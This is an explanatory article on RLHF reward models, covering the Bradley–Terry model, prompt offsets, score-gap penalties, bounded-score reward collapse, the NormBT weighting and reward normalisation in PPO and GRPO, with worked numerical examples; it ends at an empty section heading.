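# Can normalising a learned reward make it collapse to an uninformative constant?

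## What is a learned reward, and what would it mean for it to collapse?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one. People compare outputs two at a time. A neural network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give each output a single score, and the AI system then learns to produce outputs that score highly.

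In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the method to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of these comparisons was enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) divides RLHF for language models into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In this last step the language model is the policy, a probability distribution over answers to a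 prompt. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The policy seldom trains on raw scores. Engineers usually rescale them, sometimes average them over several reward models, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Whether those steps could turn the reward into an uninformative constant depends on what the raw scores meant.

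### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer together. To train it, engineers need a rule connecting scores to human choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their rewards. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Then:

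P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice people made, so the loss on a pair falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

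Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. Answer A is clear and correct, B is correct but muddled, and C is wrong. The rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The formula predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Now add ten to every score, to get 12, 11 and 10. The gaps have not moved, so neither have the predictions. In general, for any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

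[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

This c(x) is a prompt offset, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot reveal it, however many are collected. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated reward converges to the true one, but only up to an additive constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

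Changing the gaps between the rewards, however, changes the predictions. Multiplying the three rewards by ten, to get 20, 10 and 0, raises the predicted chance of choosing A over B from 73% to more than 99.99%. If people choose A about three times in four, the larger rewards fit the data badly. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, but not their overall level.

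Prompt offsets are useless for ranking answers to a single prompt, but they can matter when engineers use reward models to pick the best training examples from a pool that spans many prompts. There, an offset can lift every answer to one prompt above every answer to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested the effect of removing these offsets. For each of six open reward models, they estimated each prompt's mean score from separately generated answers, subtracted that mean, and kept the top 30% of a pool of answers with human ratings. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

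The largest loss came from a model trained on pairwise preferences, with a training loss that doesn't constrain the offset. Its offsets apparently contained some information about which prompts had good answers. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't guarantee this, so the result is specific to trained networks and this pool of data.

### From scores to a policy

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to maximise expected reward minus a penalty:

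average of r(x, y) over prompts x and answers y from π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, from which reinforcement learning starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from π₀.

This problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under π₀ by exp(r(x, y)/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. If answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, β is 1, and the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, the best policy gives A 67%, B 24% and C 9%.

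A prompt offset c(x) multiplies every term by exp(c(x)/β), and Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two rewards lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. In the limiting case, the reward is constant within each prompt and consists only of this offset, so the optimal policy is the reference policy.

Two rewards can have the same optimal policy and still produce different updates during training. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) calls an algorithm invariant only if rewards that differ by an offset that depends only on the prompt produce identical policy updates, and it counts direct preference optimisation and its own method as invariant.

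Three common additions to this pipeline each have their own job:

- Unit-variance scaling subtracts a mean from the rewards and divides by a standard deviation, which puts them on a known scale; Christiano and colleagues thought it especially apt because comparisons leave the position of the rewards open.
- An ensemble average replaces the score of one reward model with the mean score of several, so that the errors of any single model count for less.
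- A KL penalty, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), keeps the policy exploring and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model trained.

### Four outcomes

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the two measurements needed to identify what has gone wrong with a reward.

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward ranks correctly. A tie counts as a mistake unless the two answers are equally good. On real data, even a useful reward model scores well below 100%, partly because people disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the larger reward model matched labellers' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, while labellers matched one another 66.9% of the time.

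Within-prompt variance is the variance of the reward over the current policy's answers to one prompt. Razin and colleagues point out that it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy. It measures how far apart the rewards are, not whether they rank the answers correctly.

The table shows both measurements for the three answers about the sky, assuming the policy is equally likely to give each answer. A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C.

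| Outcome | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Within-prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy reward, for comparison | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 |
| All scores equal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Correct order, tiny gaps | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.700 | 3 of 3 | 0.00000067 |
| Tie | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.22 |
| Reversal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Unit variance, random order | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 1 |

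Only the row of equal scores has collapsed to a constant in the strict sense. It contains no ordering for rescaling to recover.

The row with tiny gaps looks almost the same, but its scores are the healthy ones multiplied by 0.001, plus an offset of 0.7. The multiplication shrinks the variance by a factor of a million, since variance changes with the square of the scale. The ordering is intact, and subtracting 0.7 and multiplying by a thousand recovers the healthy reward. But the preferences are weaker. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that people will choose A over C 50.05% of the time. They also give the policy very little to learn from at each step.

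Ties and reversals damage the ordering itself. A tie gives two answers the same score, so the reward no longer distinguishes them. A reversal scores the worse answer higher, which does more harm to a policy trained on it, although someone who knew about a complete reversal could fix it by negating the reward. Reversals happen in practice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that after enough optimisation, an early reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

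A reward with unit variance but random order is the hardest case to notice. Dividing by the standard deviation gives any set of scores that are not all equal a variance of one, even if they differ only by rounding errors. On a single prompt, nobody can tell a random order from a partial reversal or a lucky success, but the difference shows up over many prompts. Three answers have six possible orders, and if each is equally likely, the reward ranks half of all pairs correctly on average, the same as guessing.

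Accuracy and variance can therefore differ widely in the same reward model. The scores with tiny gaps have perfect accuracy but almost no variance, while the reversed scores have zero accuracy but the same variance as the healthy ones. Razin and colleagues prove that this mismatch can be almost arbitrarily extreme, with a perfectly accurate reward model having far lower variance than one that is nearly always wrong.

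Within-prompt variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose the healthy scores stay at 2, 1 and 0, but the policy now gives answer A 98% of the time and the others 1% each. The variance drops from 0.67 to about 0.05, even though the reward model still scores and ranks the three answers as before. A low variance in a training log might therefore mean that the reward model barely separates answers, or that the policy barely varies them.

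### Other things that go by the name of collapse

Much of the literature uses "collapse" to describe the policy rather than the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* refers to a policy "collapsing to a single mode", and *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) defines mode collapse as a generative model repeatedly producing a limited set of outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy can collapse even when the reward captures human preferences exactly. If one answer has the highest reward and there is no KL penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward gives that answer every time. They call this distribution collapse and say the KL penalty prevents it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the same penalty biases the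 policy, and they call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse.

In work on reasoning and coding models, entropy collapse means a rapid loss of randomness in the policy's outputs. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps in a run without a KL penalty, after which accuracy levelled off. A small penalty early in training slowed the decline. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, also aimed to avoid entropy collapse but found that a KL penalty mostly hindered training, because the policy had to move far from its starting point.

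The term "reward collapse" has at least two meanings, and neither is a constant score. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) uses it to mean that every prompt ends up with the same distribution of rewards, though the rewards for different answers to a prompt can still vary widely. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, uses it to mean that the average length of the reasoning drops below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on one mathematics benchmark, while accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. Rewards can still differ from answer to answer in a training run that meets this second definition.

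## Can training alone make a reward model give constant or tied scores?

Training can produce constant or tied scores before any rescaling. A reward model learns a constant when the labels show no preference between answers, and it can learn ties when its scores have upper and lower limits. But the standard loss usually has the opposite effect, and on clean labels it pushes the scores of two answers apart without limit.

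### The gap that fits the labels best

Take one prompt and two answers, A and B, and suppose that a share p of people prefer A. Write d for the reward of A minus the reward of B, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) for the Bradley–Terry probability that people choose A. The average loss on this pair is:

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share. That happens at:

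d = log(p / (1 − p))

| Share who prefer A | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite gap |

If people split evenly between A and B, the best-fitting scores tie. If they split evenly on every pair, the best-fitting reward is constant within each prompt. The loss hasn't removed any information in that case, because the data contained no majority preference to learn.

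Random labelling errors also move the gaps between scores towards zero. Suppose 75% of people prefer A, but 20% of the labels are wrong. The recorded share for A is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, and the best-fitting gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62. A still scores higher at any error rate below 50%, because most of the recorded labels still favour it. At exactly 50%, the labels split evenly and the scores tie. At 60%, the recorded share for A drops to 45% and the gap becomes −0.20, so B scores higher.

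This calculation assumes that errors affect both answers equally. Errors that favour one kind of answer can do more harm even when they are less frequent. If enough labellers mistake length for quality, most can choose a long, muddled answer over a short, clear one. The reward model then learns to rank the two in the wrong order from labels that look consistent.

When everyone prefers A, the loss reduces to log(1 + exp(−d)), which keeps falling as the gap d grows. The loss is about 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and about 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The gap grows more slowly as the slope flattens, but no finite gap minimises the loss.

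Unanimity of this sort is common because datasets often hold just one label per pair. A network flexible enough to memorise that label can fit the pair as a 100% preference, even if only 55% of people would agree with the label. A network that cannot memorise has to give similar pairs similar gaps, so it averages over their labels and gets closer to log(p/(1 − p)). The size of the gaps therefore depends on how long engineers train the network as well as on how much people agree.

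Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked this growth in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. The layer that outputs the score, called the score head, takes a weighted sum of the numbers the network uses to represent the prompt and answer. The size of these weights stayed close to its starting value throughout training. But in two models with three billion parameters each, the distance between the representations of the chosen and rejected answers kept growing, and so did the variance of that distance. Hong and colleagues attribute reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar prompts and answers to the resulting spread.

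### Which penalties shrink the gaps?

Label smoothing is one of several ways to stop the gaps from growing. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − α, so the best-fitting gap for a unanimous pair is log((1 − α)/α), or 2.20 when α is 0.1. This is mathematically the same as the random labelling error above, but added on purpose. It weakens preferences without changing their order as long as α is below one half.

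Another is a penalty on squared scores. Add λ(r_A² + r_B²) to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a unanimous pair whose scores the network can set freely, the best scores are d/2 and −d/2, and the gap solves σ(−d) = λd:

| Penalty strength λ | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | no finite gap |
| 0.01 | 3.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.05 |

A strong penalty can make the gaps between scores so small that the reward looks constant on a plot, but the order stays correct. At a gap of zero, the penalty has no slope, while the preference loss has a slope of 0.5 − p, where p is the share of comparisons that favour A. Any majority for A therefore leaves a positive gap.

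Hong and colleagues propose something that sounds similar and works quite differently. Their batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation penalises the square of the average score in a training batch:

penalty = (average of all the scores in the batch)²

The penalty controls the overall level of the scores, which comparisons within a prompt do not determine. Scores of 1 and −1 average zero, as do scores of 100 and −100, so both pairs have zero penalty even though the second gap is a hundred times the first. Scores of 101 and 99 have a gap of only 2, but their average is 100, so their penalty is 10,000 before weighting.

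Even the offset of each prompt's scores remains partly unconstrained, because an offset of +5 on one prompt can cancel an offset of −5 on another. Random batches make this cancellation unreliable. The penalty, averaged over random batches of B pairs, equals the square of the overall mean score plus the variance of the pairs' midpoints divided by B. It therefore discourages differences between prompt offsets, but only weakly when batches are large.

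Hong and colleagues instead argue that the method restrains extreme scores, and they print a gradient proportional to each answer's own score. But differentiating the penalty they define gives the batch average divided by B, which is the same for every answer in the batch. The gradient they print is for a penalty on squared scores. Their explanation therefore doesn't follow from the penalty they define, although the benefits they measured may be real for some other reason.

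Those benefits are mixed. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts pairs of answers by difficulty, Hong and colleagues' strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The results were better in policy training, where they scored policies with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for true preferences. The gold score of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model stopped improving halfway through, while that of the policy trained on the regularised model kept improving.

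Hong and colleagues also tried normalising inside the loss, by dividing the gap between each pair of scores by √(r_A² + r_B²). The loss then does not depend on the scale of the scores, so 0.001 and −0.001 give the same loss as 10 and −10. The normalised gap also cannot exceed √2, which limits the predicted probability to about 80%. Reward models trained this way underperformed in all four test settings, which combined familiar and unfamiliar prompts with answers from familiar and unfamiliar models. They conclude that the size of the representation carries information that a reward model should keep.

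### When every prompt gets the same scores

The penalties so far leave scores free to take any value. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* studies a reward model whose scores must lie between 0 and 1, for instance because its last step is a sigmoid. Labellers rank n answers to each prompt from best to worst, and training maximises a sum over all pairs:

S = sum of U(r_i − r_j) over pairs in which answer i ranks above answer j

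Here U is an increasing function of the gap. The usual choice is log σ, which gives the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign flipped.

S depends only on the scores and their ranks, so the scores that maximise it for one prompt also maximise it for every other prompt with the same number of answers.

With three answers and U = log σ, the best scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The top answer gets the maximum score because raising it improves the fit on both of its pairs, and the bottom answer gets the minimum because lowering it does the same. The middle answer settles halfway because log σ increases less with each equal increase in the gap between two scores.

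Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand, and the answers, ranked from best to worst, are "Wellington, on the North Island", "Wellington" and "Auckland". Another prompt asks for a short story, and the ranked answers are an excellent story, a middling one and a poor one. A network that fits both rankings perfectly scores each set 1, 0.5 and 0, so it puts the same gap between the two correct answers about the capital as between the excellent and middling stories.

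The paper's first theorem makes this precise. It assumes that U is strictly increasing and strongly concave, meaning that its curve bends downwards by at least some fixed amount μ everywhere. There is then a unique set of best scores r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ within the allowed range. If the network's total over the whole dataset falls short of the maximum by no more than μnε²/2, then for every prompt x and every rank i:

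|r(x, yᵢ) − r̂ᵢ − c(x)| ≤ ε

Every prompt has nearly the same scores, apart from a prompt offset c(x). The allowance is strict because it is shared across the entire dataset rather than given to each prompt, so the theorem applies to a network that has fitted its training rankings almost perfectly.

None of this makes the reward constant. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 rank all three answers correctly, and their within-prompt variance is 0.17 if the policy gives each answer equally often. But the scores no longer reflect differences between prompts, and in particular they don't show whether the second-best answer is nearly as good as the best.

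This matters when a policy trains on the scores. With a KL coefficient β of 0.25, a score gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e², or about 7.4, relative to the reference policy. The factor is the same whether the gap reflects a factual error or a slight difference in polish. The paper suggests that reward models of this kind may partly explain GPT-4's poor calibration after RLHF, but does not test this experimentally.

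The argument also holds only if each prompt has a single strict ranking. If many people compare the same two answers and disagree, the loss depends on the share p who prefer one of them, and the score gap that minimises the loss can differ from prompt to prompt. An identical distribution of scores across prompts therefore results from memorising rankings, which show which answer won but not by how much.

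### How a ceiling and a floor create ties

Bounded scores can also lose part of the ordering. Suppose labellers rank four answers, A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and U is log σ. The scores that maximise S are then 1, 1, 0 and 0, so A ties with B and C ties with D.

Lowering B slightly from those scores would break its tie with A and improve the fit on the pair A–B at a rate of 0.5 per unit of score. But it would also move B closer to C and D, worsening the fit on B–C and B–D at a rate of about 0.27 each. The combined loss of about 0.54 outweighs the gain, so B stays at the ceiling. By symmetry, C stays at the floor. The labels put all six pairs in a strict order, but the best-fitting scores preserve only four of those orderings and tie the other two pairs.

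*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* proves a general version for large numbers of answers. Write U′(z) for the slope of U at gap z, and raise the score of the k-th best of n answers slightly. The fit worsens on the k − 1 pairs with better answers, at a rate of at most U′(0) each. It improves on the n − k pairs with worse answers, at a rate of at least U′(1) each. For answers near the top of the ranking, the improvement wins and they all pile up at the ceiling. The same thing happens at the floor. In the limit of many answers, the share at each end is at least:

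U′(1) / (U′(0) + U′(1))

For U(z) = log σ(z), the slope is 0.5 at zero and about 0.27 at one, so the bound is 35%. At least 70% of all answers then score exactly 0 or 1, and at least 24% of randomly drawn pairs tie. The training loss causes these ties, so they are different from any that might come from applying a bounded transformation to finished scores.

How many ties appear depends heavily on U:

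| U(z) | Scores in the limit of many answers |
|---|---|
| z | Half at 0 and half at 1 |
| log σ(z) | At least 35% at each end |
| log σ(4z) | At least 3.5% at each end |
| log z | Crowded towards the ends, without exact ties |
| −1/z | Spread evenly, without exact ties |

Replacing z with 4z has the same effect as widening the allowed range from one unit to four, and lowers the guaranteed share at each end tenfold. The functions log z and −1/z rule out ties because they fall to minus infinity as a gap closes. Many reward models, including those that Hong and colleagues trained, have a score head with no upper or lower bound, so this theorem doesn't apply to them.

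### What the experiments found

The paper tests its predictions in two experiments. The first trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, on ranked answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The dataset had 128 prompts with exactly five answers each, which gives ten pairs per prompt, and training went through it ten times. Repeating such a small dataset this often favours memorisation.

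The paper's plot sorts each prompt's five scores and shows the average and the spread across prompts at every rank. As training went on, this spread narrowed, so the prompts' sorted scores converged on a common pattern. The caption describes this as convergence "towards a single value", but the five answers to one prompt do not end up with equal scores.

The second experiment used the length of an answer in words as the reward model's known target. The researchers trained DeBERTa V3, a smaller language model, on 8,192 questions with eight answers each. They made the answers by cutting long texts short. The lengths were spread almost evenly between 10 and 80 words for "open-ended" questions and clustered around 30 or 60 words for "closed-ended" ones. A sentence added to each prompt showed which type of question it was.

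A good reward model would have given the two types different distributions of scores. With one fixed U for all questions, the distributions merged during training. Under log σ(4z), the lowest two scores were 0 and the highest two were 1. These ties match the direct solution of the eight-answer problem, which gives scores of about 1, 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0 and 0. The 3.5% bound doesn't guarantee any ties among only eight answers.

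The paper proposes choosing U according to the prompt. For closed-ended questions it uses U(z) = z, which drives scores to 0 or 1, and for open-ended questions it uses U(z) = −1/z, which spreads them out. With this method, the two types of question had different score distributions on both the training questions and 16 test questions. For prompts that mix a factual question with a creative one, the paper recommends log σ.

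The remedy succeeded partly because the researchers had assigned the types themselves and written them into the prompts. With real prompts, someone has to decide how open-ended each one is, and the paper suggests asking human labellers or another language model. The remedy also creates ties on purpose. Under U(z) = z, four of eight answers tie for the top score even if labellers could rank them. Engineers may want this for a question with one right answer, but it discards any further preference for clarity or style.

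Stopping training early also prevents the scores from converging, but according to the paper, the stopping point is arbitrary and the model might miss other useful features. The paper attributes the narrow range of prompts to limited computing power. It does not establish how best to choose U or whether the changed reward model would make a language model better at judging its own uncertainty.

### Why close answers can stay close

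A reward model without a ceiling can still end up with near-ties, simply because training barely separates some answers. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, trace this to the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss. For the weights of the score head, the size of the update from one pair is:

(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h_A − h_B‖

Here A is the chosen answer, and h_A and h_B are the representations of the two answers. The factor 1 − σ(d) is the prediction error, which grows as the model's ranking gets worse. The other factor is the distance between the representations, which does not depend on whether the ranking is right.

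Suppose a reward model misranks two pairs of answers, with a score gap of −1 on each, so the prediction error is 0.73 for both. If the representations are 10 apart in one pair and 0.5 apart in the other, the updates to the score head's weights have sizes 7.3 and 0.37. The change in each gap is proportional to the square of the distance. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the score head moves the distant pair's gap by 0.73 and the close pair's by about 0.002, a ratio of 400 to 1. If the two representations are identical, the answers tie whatever the weights are, and the score head receives no update from the pair.

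Ranking close pairs correctly can matter a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor are identical except that one checks whether j is prime and the other checks n, and only the first works. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs from the reasoning category had the closest representations and produced the smallest updates on average.

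The link with distance is less exact for the rest of the network. Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound on the update by assuming that nearby representations respond similarly to changes in the network's weights. Their measurements support it fairly well. The correlation between the distance and the full sensitivity of the gap was 0.93 in one model, and in the other it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 later.

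Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = running average of the distance / (this pair's distance + a tiny constant)

The weight gives close pairs more influence and distant pairs less. The running average keeps the typical weight near one as the representations grow, and the constant prevents division by zero. In the example above, both updates to the score head would be the same size. The gaps would still move by different amounts, but the ratio would fall from 400:1 to 20:1. Unlike the normalised loss that Hong and colleagues tried, NormBT changes only how much each pair counts and leaves the scores and predicted probabilities unchanged.

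Xie and colleagues tested it on two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in all four combinations, and accuracy on reasoning rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. When they repeated the test with five random seeds and half the data from one dataset, reasoning improved by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Most of the extra correct predictions came from pairs with close representations, as the theory predicts. Some other results got worse, including accuracy on the chat category, which fell from 86.0% to 83.8% in one combination.

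Without the running average, one model's average accuracy fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% it reached with ordinary training. Label smoothing alone also lowered that model's accuracy, to 70.0%, but smoothing combined with NormBT raised it to 73.5%. Xie and colleagues think smoothing most harms close pairs, whose updates are already small.

They also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 402 sampled answers, and a larger reward model scored NormBT's choices higher. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so it is still unknown whether the wider separation of close answers helps policy training.

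NormBT gives a large weight to pairs of close answers, regardless of why they are close. The pair might be two programs that differ by one decisive variable, or two near-copies that a labeller ranked at random. Xie and colleagues used curated data and had removed pairs with identical ratings, which left few random rankings to amplify. They warn that noisier datasets, or ones with many near-duplicates, may need extra handling.

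## Can subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation change the ordering?

It can't, as long as every answer goes through the same subtraction and the same division. Global scaling uses one mean m and one standard deviation s for all prompts:

z(x, y) = (r(x, y) − m) / s

For two answers to the same prompt, the mean cancels:

z(x, y₁) − z(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / s

Normalising divides the gap between any two scores by the standard deviation s. Since s is positive, the gap keeps its sign, so the answer that scored higher still scores higher, tied answers stay tied, and no new ties appear. Dividing by s also divides the variance by s², which leaves it above zero if it was above zero before. Global scaling therefore cannot turn a varying reward into a constant. Anyone who keeps s and the mean m can recover each original score from its normalised score z as s × z + m.

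The proof holds for any fixed number m and any fixed positive number s, not just the true mean and standard deviation. For example, the standard deviation formula in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) squares each reward before subtracting the mean, apparently a misprint. Rewards normalised with this formula would not have unit variance, but the answers would stay in the same order.

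The proof assumes exact arithmetic. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, common in language model training, represents numbers between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5. Scores of 100.0 and 100.2 therefore both round to 100.0, and subtracting a mean afterwards cannot separate them.

Scaling does change the size of the gaps, so engineers can no longer read the scaled gaps as the log-odds of human choices.

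### Why engineers rescale rewards

Subtracting a mean makes policy updates less noisy. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equal probability, their rewards are 101 and 100, and one parameter controls the log-odds of choosing A. A basic policy-gradient update is +50.5 when the policy samples A and −50 when it samples B. The average update, 0.25, correctly favours A, but each individual update is almost entirely noise. Subtracting the mean reward, 100.5, changes the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, and both samples then produce an update of 0.25. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* makes the general point that a baseline preserves the relative order but changes the variance of the gradients.

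Dividing by a standard deviation lets engineers reuse training settings when the reward model changes. Christiano and colleagues' rewards came from several separately normalised predictors. They scaled these rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games. They called the Atari scale arbitrary. They could have adjusted the learning rate and the exploration bonus instead, but 0.05 let them keep the settings they used with the games' real rewards.

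Their experiments do not show how much normalisation helped. They tested six changes to their method, including training a single predictor and removing one form of regularisation, but never trained without normalisation.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept a target standard deviation of 0.05. They recomputed the mean and standard deviation every 100,000 agent steps, using the clips that annotators had compared so far. They chose 0.05 by experiment and described deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

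Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the practice to a language model, GPT-2. They scaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original language model's answers to prompts from the dataset, to keep the reward's scale consistent throughout training. When they collected new comparisons during policy training, they retrained the reward model 19 more times, each time with a new random output layer. Without scaling, the size of the rewards, and therefore their weight relative to the KL penalty, could have jumped at each retraining.

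Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced this work and closely matched its learning curves on the style tasks. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used. In their code, normalisation is a single line:

scaled reward = reward × gain + bias

The code samples answers from the original model, measures the mean m and standard deviation s of their rewards, and sets the gain to 1/s and the bias to −m/s. It does this before and after training the reward model. Since the original model never changes, these statistics stay fixed while the policy learns. The rewards of the policy's answers can drift from mean 0 and variance 1. This drift is useful because a rising mean shows that the policy is getting more reward.

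### What open training libraries do now

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, report that most open-source PPO code for language models still uses global scaling, with statistics from a separate calibration dataset. A 2026 version of OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* includes a flag for normalising rewards in its example of running a reward model on a server.

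Libraries also support methods that scale rewards separately for each prompt. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and standardises their rewards against one another. As of 2026, *GRPO Trainer*, in Hugging Face's TRL documentation, describes three settings, all of which subtract the mean reward of the prompt's own answers. The default then divides by the standard deviation of those answers' rewards, the "batch" setting divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole training batch, and the last setting doesn't divide. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists the same options and default. OpenRLHF offers GRPO and a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

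The proof covers all of these settings within a single prompt, because every answer to that prompt shares the same m and s, but it does not cover comparisons between prompts. Per-prompt scaling can rank a mediocre answer to one prompt above an excellent answer to another because the mediocre answer was scaled against worse answers.

### How global scaling can leave the signal too small

A reward can have unit variance overall and still barely separate the answers to any one prompt. When every prompt has the same number of answers, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

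total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompts' mean scores

Suppose a reward model gives four answers to one prompt scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, and four answers to another prompt scores of −3.0, −2.9, −2.8 and −2.7. The variance within each prompt is 0.0125. The prompts' means are 2.15 and −2.85, and the variance of those means is 6.25. The total variance is 6.2625, and 0.2% of it lies within prompts.

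Global scaling subtracts the overall mean of −0.35 and divides by the overall standard deviation of 2.50:

| | Raw scores | After global scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | 0.94, 0.98, 1.02, 1.06 |
| Prompt 2 | −3.0, −2.9, −2.8, −2.7 | −1.06, −1.02, −0.98, −0.94 |
| Total variance | 6.26 | 1 |
| Standard deviation within each prompt | 0.112 | 0.045 |

The order is unchanged, but the scaled reward is close to 1 for every answer to the first prompt and close to −1 for every answer to the second. An engineer who checks only the total variance would see a value of 1, which looks fine.

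Scaling didn't create this imbalance. The share of variance within prompts is 0.2% both before and after. But scaling shrank the gaps between answers to 40% of their original size, while the learning rate and the KL coefficient stayed the same. The amount of shrinkage depends on the distance between the two prompts' mean scores:

| Distance between the prompts' means | Standard deviation within each prompt after scaling |
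|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.022 |

This distance can come entirely from prompt offsets, which don't affect comparisons within a prompt. Two reward models could therefore predict human choices equally well but differ greatly in the strength of the signal they give the policy after global scaling.

The large differences between prompts also make the policy harder to train. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. If each answer is treated as a single step, its advantage is its reward minus that prediction. For the first prompt, a correct prediction of 1.00 gives the four answers advantages of −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. A prediction of 0.90 gives them 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, so even the worst answer gets a positive advantage. A critic predicting scores that range from −1 to 1 could easily be wrong by 0.1.

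Subtracting each prompt's mean removes the need for such a prediction, but the gaps stay small unless the divisor also changes. If the batch were these eight raw scores, TRL's "batch" setting would still give advantages of only about −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 for each prompt.

### When clipping creates ties

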